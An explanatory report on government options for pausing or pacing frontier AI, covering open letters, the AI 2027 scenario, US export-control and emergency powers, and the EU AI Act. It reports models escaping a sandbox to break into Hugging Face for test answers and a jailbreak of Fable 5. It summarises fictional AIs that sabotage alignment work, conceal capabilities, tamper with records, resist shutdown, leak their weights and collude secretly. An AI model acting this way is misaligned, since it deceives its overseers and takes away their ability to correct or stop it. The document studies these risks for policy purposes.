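# Whether governments can halt or slow frontier AI development and negotiate with rival AI powers

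## What does it mean to halt or slow frontier AI, and who has asked for it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the projects that build them. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have proposed stopping this work for a time, slowing it, or never letting it pass a certain point. These proposals are often all called a "pause", but they would interrupt different steps in making a model, and so would require different things of governments.

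### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The model's abilities come from training rather than hand-written rules. Developers run huge amounts of text, images and other data through the network, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better. This initial training produces a model with broad but unrefined abilities. In post-training, developers refine it with more selective data, feedback and practice problems. Running the finished model for users is called inference. This also takes computing power, especially for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

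Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The reviewers also noted that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger initial training runs. A rule that capped only the initial run would miss a growing part of what makes models better.

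Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips in data centres. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably more than a million. Its list of the five best-resourced frontier developers also includes xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* shows that the United States and China are far ahead of all other countries. This concentration makes a slowdown worth discussing, because it would need the cooperation, willing or not, of a small number of firms and two governments rather than thousands of laboratories.

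### Why speed became a political question

For most of the field's history, the speed at which human researchers could think, write code and run experiments limited AI progress. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do this work themselves, loosens that limit. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. If models build better models at an increasing pace, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability.

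In a statement that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond explained why this would matter even to people who welcome the technology. Because humans work slowly, there used to be gaps between new models in which researchers could test for dangerous abilities and companies could repair their defences. With full automation, Hammond expects leaps that recently took three to six months to happen at least once every 24 hours, which is faster than legislatures and safety testers work.

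### Four things that go by the name of a pause

A government can stop the release of a model. In June 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). But the developer can still run a model in-house when the public cannot use it, including for the research that leads to its successor. Stopping a release also doesn't work on open-weight models that are already out, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them.

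Stopping a *training run* intervenes earlier in development. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this voluntarily in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. They largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Such a stop is hard to sustain because chips and research ideas keep accumulating while it lasts.

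*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities rise without stopping them. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told critics that the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and that progress would still be much faster than it is now. Pacing in this sense is a weaker demand than it sounds, because the public would still see AI progress accelerate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a conditional version. Officials would specify in advance which kinds of automated research carry severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold into such research, incentives would steer its staff and compute away from it and towards safety work or spreading the uses of existing models.

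A *ban on superintelligence* would prohibit developing AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Unlike pacing, which limits the speed of development, it would let developers build less capable AI as fast as they like. It is hard to know in advance whether a model would cross the limit, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they have trained it.

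### The demands, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The laboratories ignored it, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories wanted if the companies refused. In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

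Until June 2026, pressure to halt or slow frontier AI had come mostly from outside the leading companies. That month Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Within days OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

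On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control them, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

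*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a first-day copy of the letter, which lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous; the total later passed 1,300. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) relays an early tally of 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind. These made up about 4% of the three workforces, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's, so the letter does not show what most employees think. It carries weight because senior people signed it and because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

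Beyond that, the signatories did not specify which activities to slow, by how much, on what evidence or on whose decision. Mowshowitz considers this skilful drafting because it let people with very different estimates of the danger sign the same text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, called the wording soft-pedalling. He wrote that a bridge would close at once if engineers disagreed as widely about its safety.

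Others soon asked for more. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development now, quoting their own written promises to stop if they could not keep their models safe. In an early September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

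Days later, Amodei (2026) made the fullest argument from inside the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm of agents that disregarded its instructions in the same way could do a great deal of damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

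He also explained why he had thought the 2023 letter made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Current models show the faults that researchers need to understand, and an extra year or two of work on them could, in his view, greatly reduce the danger. The essay proposes three steps:

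- embedded auditors, who are outside inspectors with access like that of an employee, at every frontier company;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify their compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. In November it added an experiment in which, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Some critics consider this far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who proposes to ease off the accelerator when the only safe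 course is to stop the car.

### The case against slowing down

Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would mean more deaths from diseases that AI could have cured. IFP also counts lost economic growth and scientific discoveries among the harms. A great deal of money also depends on continued progress, with roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to AI, according to Axios. This objection is strongest against a full halt and much weaker against a scheme like IFP's, under which companies would put more of their compute into applying the models they already have.

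The most influential objection in Washington is China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause, saying that "the Chinese won't pause". Many supporters of pacing partly agree. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. They propose an agreement, and Washington and Beijing have since opened a dialogue on AI. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the premise that each does better by racing. He argues that if the work is dangerous enough, a laboratory that carries on harms itself as well, so stopping first is rational and makes it easier for others to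 follow.

Critics have also questioned the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere, but observes that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that bank inspectors have power because the law puts them there, whereas a company can dismiss inspectors it has invited. David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", shares the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He told the laboratories to slow down by themselves if they were worried, and would leave discipline to product liability instead of an official approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, defended the signatories, saying that all those he knew meant what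 they had signed. Suspicion of the companies is a good reason not to let them write the rules, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

Finally, many people doubt that an intelligence explosion is near. Sacks called the fears "a panic" in an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). IFP's review of the evidence gives more careful reasons for doubt. Anthropic's own tests suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. Research could also run short of data, or skills from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier ones. Newer evidence favours the other side. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months,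 compared with the seven months IFP had used. Faster progress does not prove that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, but it leaves less time to find out whether it has.

### What the public thinks

In a poll of 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 2026). The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only around half, or slightly fewer, said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). These answers give a government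 room to act, but they are not a mandate for a halt, since a person can think AI is moving too fast and still refuse to give up its benefits or the lead over China. It is also unclear whom the public would trust with the decision, since 39% said that neither party would handle AI well.

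## How does the AI 2027 scenario imagine a slowdown?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines, month by month, how officials with incomplete evidence and a rival close behind might decide whether to slow AI development. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, after repeatedly asking what would happen next and starting over many times. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 a committee votes on whether to keep using OpenBrain's best model, and the story then splits into two endings. In "Race" the committee carries on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In "Slowdown" it restrains the model, and humanity survives and grows rich. They wrote Race first because it seemed to them the most plausible course, then added Slowdown as a more hopeful ending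 from roughly the same premises.

### The warning and the vote

By September 2027 OpenBrain's model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, and its copies together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions it rewarded answers that merely looked honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 therefore treats the company's rules as an annoyance and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

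The evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is suggestive but inconclusive. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some tasks in alignment research, which aims to keep AI to its intended goals, when random noise is added to them. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been sabotaging that work on purpose. Probes that read its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but they also raise false alarms. The safety team has also trained deliberately misaligned models and found that its methods would not reliably detect or fix them. This shows that OpenBrain could fail to notice a scheming model, but doesn't prove that it has one.

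OpenBrain's safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have an older model, Agent-3, design a more transparent replacement. Company leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. It gains a say over the model without a new law by expanding an existing contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of executives and several government employees.

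Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. In the Race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, and humanity goes extinct. In the Slowdown ending, two members switch sides, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the same leak and backlash come before the vote in Race, so the story gives little reason to expect one result over the other.

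### What the slowdown consists of

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies used to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. Weaker models read all of these messages, and the safety team uses the lies it finds in them to train a lie detector.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. It had about ten people with experience of the problem, so its expertise grows fivefold, and the newcomers make groupthink less likely. The enlarged team takes saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its research. Because the versions can't agree on a story, they contradict one another. The team discovers that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, and had hidden this so that it could shape Agent-5.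 OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after this discovery. The outsiders can help make the case against Agent-4 convincing only because the committee restricted it while the evidence was still circumstantial.

The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can follow. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it cannot plot unnoticed, and the team learns from its reasoning how its goals went wrong. After many rounds of retraining, and with hundreds more researchers, OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028. It is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October 2027.

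The slowdown therefore delays AI development by about three months, without halting it for good or banning superintelligence. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with Safer-4. By then AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that the model is safe. Some human researchers beg for more time, but the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

### Who gets the computing power

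In AI 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to close the advanced AI projects of the five American companies that trail OpenBrain. The Act gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. Most of the companies' compute goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. The plan depends on the consent of the companies' leaders, who do not sue and who accept token payments in return for joining the new power structure.

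The merger puts a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president, in control of the most powerful AI in the world, and a few of them fantasise about taking over. To prevent plots, each member can read the logs of everyone else's dealings with the models. Even in its hopeful ending, AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually hands its power to Congress or keeps it for good.

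### The settlement with China

By December 2027 the United States and China have models of similar ability, but China fears that America's compute will give it an insurmountable lead. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merged international project and an inspection agency. They reach no agreement, because neither government wants to appear to give in or believes that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty. In February 2028 Safer-3 gives the president several options, including a compromise, and he chooses to try to win outright. Both countries begin building robot factories and new weapons.

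At a summit in June, the Americans warn that China's model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and propose a set of tests. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 sabotaged them, and the talks stall.

The AIs then make the deal themselves. DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it does not care about China and offers to betray the country. Under their deal, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. They also write a decoy peace treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

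To enforce both bargains, the AIs jointly design a new model, Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is to uphold the treaty, along with chips that can run nothing else. The two countries replace their old chips at the same pace, under international monitoring. If one side broke the treaty when the work was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Hidden data centres matter less because a country's own converted systems would hunt them down. In 2030 the AIs help bring down the Chinese Communist Party in a bloodless coup, and a world government under American control follows. This ending would give a Chinese leader a strong reason never to let an AI negotiate for China.

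The Race ending contains nearly the same treaty, but both countries' AIs are misaligned and design Consensus-1 to serve only themselves. It later kills humanity with biological weapons. This method of enforcing a treaty can therefore be trusted only as far as the AIs that build it.

### What the good ending depends on

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 goes well because of five conditions, each of which could easily fail: OpenBrain gets a warning in time, is far enough ahead to slow down, answers to a committee willing to act, can still restrain its model, and faces a rival willing to make a deal.

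AI 2027 considers it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4. Its memory and much of its reasoning consist of long strings of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 predicts that misalignment will be much easier to notice if the first models to automate AI research still think mostly in plain English. A warning can also come without a leak, as when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. But Agent-4 leaves only scattered anomalies that each have an innocent explanation, and these are harder to notice than a break-in.

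In AI 2027, the slowdown uses up OpenBrain's two-month lead by December. America recovers because it has far more compute than China, and by then AIs do all the research on both sides, so human ingenuity can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. Without that compute advantage, the vote to slow down would have given the lead to a Chinese model that is also misaligned.

The committee has very little time. In the Race ending, Agent-5 is in use by November and understands company politics better than any human. It prevents evidence that might alarm the committee from appearing and supplies reassuring evidence instead, so a committee that waited for proof would soon depend on the AI it suspected for its information. AI 2027 estimates that December 2027 is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

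China asks for a slowdown in both endings. In the Race ending, it offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027, and the president turns them down because America is winning. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what Beijing would do, but it illustrates how a race can continue even when China would pause. Human diplomats do not reach an agreement in either ending without AIs directing the talks.

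### Would the model let itself be stopped?

Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and is cleverer than the people investigating it. Soon after publication, a reader asked why it would let them lock its memory without resisting. One author replied that its abilities might be uneven, superb in AI research but weaker in office politics. The author added that the committee might also have decided where Agent-4 couldn't see and acted before it could react, and that an earlier escape attempt would have been very risky.

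The reader was not satisfied, arguing that locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system that guards the network. Agent-4 could also have done something quieter than escape, such as planting a backdoor, letting a competitor steal its weights, or leaking damaging information about committee members who favoured caution. The author answered that none of this had happened in the group's war games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and called the objection the best so far. In January 2026 Kokotajlo conceded that the ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

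*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld of the AI Futures Project, makes two main changes to AI 2027. Two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's model, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Expecting a shutdown, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and forms an alliance with China's leading model. When a memo warning that Agent-4 may be misaligned leaks, the White House orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. The president still shuts it down, based on a finding that it is more likely than not misaligned.

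The order comes too late. Agent-4 publishes its weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen countries start using it. An Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States does not stop. The AIs then reach a settlement among themselves in which the two misaligned models take three quarters of the universe beyond Earth, and Elara-3 and its human allies get the rest. The public treaty starts with a crude measure, shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute. Later, a version of Consensus-1 takes over and a speed limit replaces the ban on development.

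In this version, the government does what the safety team wanted and acts on weaker evidence than OpenBrain's leaders demanded, but it still fails to contain the model. A shutdown order works only while the government can reach every copy of the model, so securing the weights matters as much as being willing to order a shutdown.

Close competition makes each company more reluctant to slow down, but it also pushes them to release powerful models sooner. Four deaths in a hospital that uses one of these models alert the public and Congress before the crisis. Competition also gives the president another strong model to fall back on, which makes Agent-4 easier to give up. The comparison with *AI 2027* is imperfect, however, because Veld also made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent.

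### What a scenario is worth as evidence

Writing a plan as a story forces its author to say what each party does next and why, which can expose gaps that a general argument hides. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's own work. In a later story, its members wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause early on, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. They argue that a proposal has a serious problem if nobody can turn it into a plausible story, though being able to do so doesn't show that the proposal is good.

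A scenario follows a single path and does not show which steps are likely or which ones the outcome depends on. Detail also makes a story easier to picture, and people tend to rate what they can easily picture as more probable. The project therefore recommends policies that would work in many different futures. Taking the same precaution, Britain's Government Office for Science sets out five contrasting futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* and expects the real one to mix elements of each.

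Some of *AI 2027* can already be checked. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the group's models before publication, initially thought the story far-fetched, but a year later they found many of its specific predictions strikingly close to reality. This record lends some support to the story's account of technical progress, but none to the 6–4 vote, the companies' consent to a merger or the treaty, since nothing comparable has happened yet.

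The authors did not offer Slowdown as a plan. They prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they reject many of the later choices and consider the ending's technical assumptions optimistic. They describe the ending as muddling through with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They set out their recommendations later, in *AI 2040*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) is harsher. It praises the scenario as a whole but calls Race its only realistic path, and finds in Slowdown "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

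## What legal powers do governments have to stop a frontier AI project?

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the White House uses an expanded contract to gain influence over the leading AI company and the Defense Production Act to shut down that company's rivals. In the first real case, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department instead used export control law, which governs what American firms may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models. The models became available again on July 1. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the result as a de facto licensing system, under rules that the government had still not published. Both the order and the licensing system applied to the release of models. Stopping a company from training a model, or from using one internally, is legally much harder.

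### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend their software.

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

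Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, and the two sides later gave different ones. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify weaknesses in software. David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the weaknesses were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that further tests showed several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a weakness, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too.

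Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Without seeing the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the order.

The controls ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He kept Fable 5 blocked and reserved the right to change the approved list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.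 Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for testing them.

The public could not use Fable 5 for 19 days, but Anthropic's other models stayed online. The order did not forbid the company from training a successor, and its American staff could still use the two models in-house. The order made some sense as a response to the risk that customers would use the models for hacking, but it would have done little to limit automated AI research beyond taking the models away from foreign researchers.

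### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually changes the rules by publishing new ones, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. BIS has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. BIS had never before used one to cut off access to an AI model.

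Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence for items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for a worldwide ban that covered Canadian office workers as well as Chinese spies.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers to prompts but never the model's weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and it still had those opinions on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House passed a bill in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members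 thought BIS lacked it.

Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might stretch this rule to cover ordinary use of an AI model. The government could argue that access gives away the technology because it allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. But engineers can also laboriously work back from object code, which computers run, to the readable source code that programmers write, and the rules do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The possibility of distillation therefore seems a weak reason to treat access to a model as one.

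A narrower argument might work better. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. If so, the government could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all the model's answers it would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

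Rozenshtein considers model weights best suited to export controls, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would barely affect customers, since the weights never leave the company's servers, but it would bar many foreign employees from working with them. This is about the most that export law can do to restrict a training project inside the United States. The project could lose some of its best researchers, but citizens and permanent residents could continue the work.

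Open-weight models are harder still to control. Export rules exempt widely published software. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once the weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. The First Amendment might also protect weights as speech. Vagle (2026) considers this unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but still recommends that any licensing system include safeguards for speech.

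A lawsuit over the June order could have tested some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Even a legally doubtful order can stop a release, because a company facing criminal penalties will probably comply long before a court rules.

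### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, comes closer to covering AI training. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) rank it among the most promising existing powers in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, but conclude that a full licensing system would need a new law.

One part of the Act lets the president demand information from companies. The Biden administration used it to make developers report on the training of their largest models, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training. A government can use such a rule to learn that a training run is under way, but not to stop it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement.

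Another part lets the president prioritise defence contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the government could claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could do a frontier training run. Private projects would then lack the compute they need for both training and internal use, but frontier development would slow only if the government also restrained its own project.

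Whether a president could do this is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Critics of Biden's reporting rule argued that the Act is about production and does not allow restrictions. Bullock and colleagues did not find this a convincing objection to collecting information. It would be a stronger objection to an order whose purpose was to stop production. The Act also lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

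### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has already used it to ban certain cloud services for Russia, so it offers a better precedent than export law for cutting off remote access. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from the Act, which arguably include a model's answers. The most relevant emergency declaration, Executive Order 13873, also fits poorly because it was meant to keep dangerous foreign technology out of the United States. Harvard Law Review considers this route even shakier than export controls. The Act is also hard to use against an American company that trains a model at home, because it covers only dealings in which foreigners have an interest.

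Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 could give the government broader power over data centres. It allows the government to seize or shut down electronic "devices" in a national emergency, and these might include servers. If so, the president could stop training, internal use and public access all at once. Bullock and colleagues think this power is unlikely to be used. A company could argue that Congress never meant a 1934 communications law to cover AI, and the Supreme Court has become reluctant to find sweeping economic powers in old or vague statutes.

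### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed a gentler measure, Executive Order 14409. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of model development or release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer could decline to take part.

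After June 12, that became a risky choice. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. On June 26, at the government's request but without any published order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that this should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but kept it secret.

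The arrangement works because companies agree to it. If the administration made it compulsory without a plausible basis in a statute, courts would immediately block it, according to an analysis in Just Security. While it stays informal, companies have little to challenge. The arrangement applies only to the release of a model, and coverage depends on how well the model can hack, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could automate AI research might not qualify.

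Critics object to the intervention for different reasons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* opposes the intervention itself, arguing that all software has faults that need repair and the government cannot treat each one as a national security crisis. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but warns that under secret rules an administration could give its own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the opposition. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if it comes from a statute and rests on technical facts. Such a law would make a stop easier to defend in court, though probably slower to impose than one ordered by letter.

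### The European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can appeal to the EU's courts.

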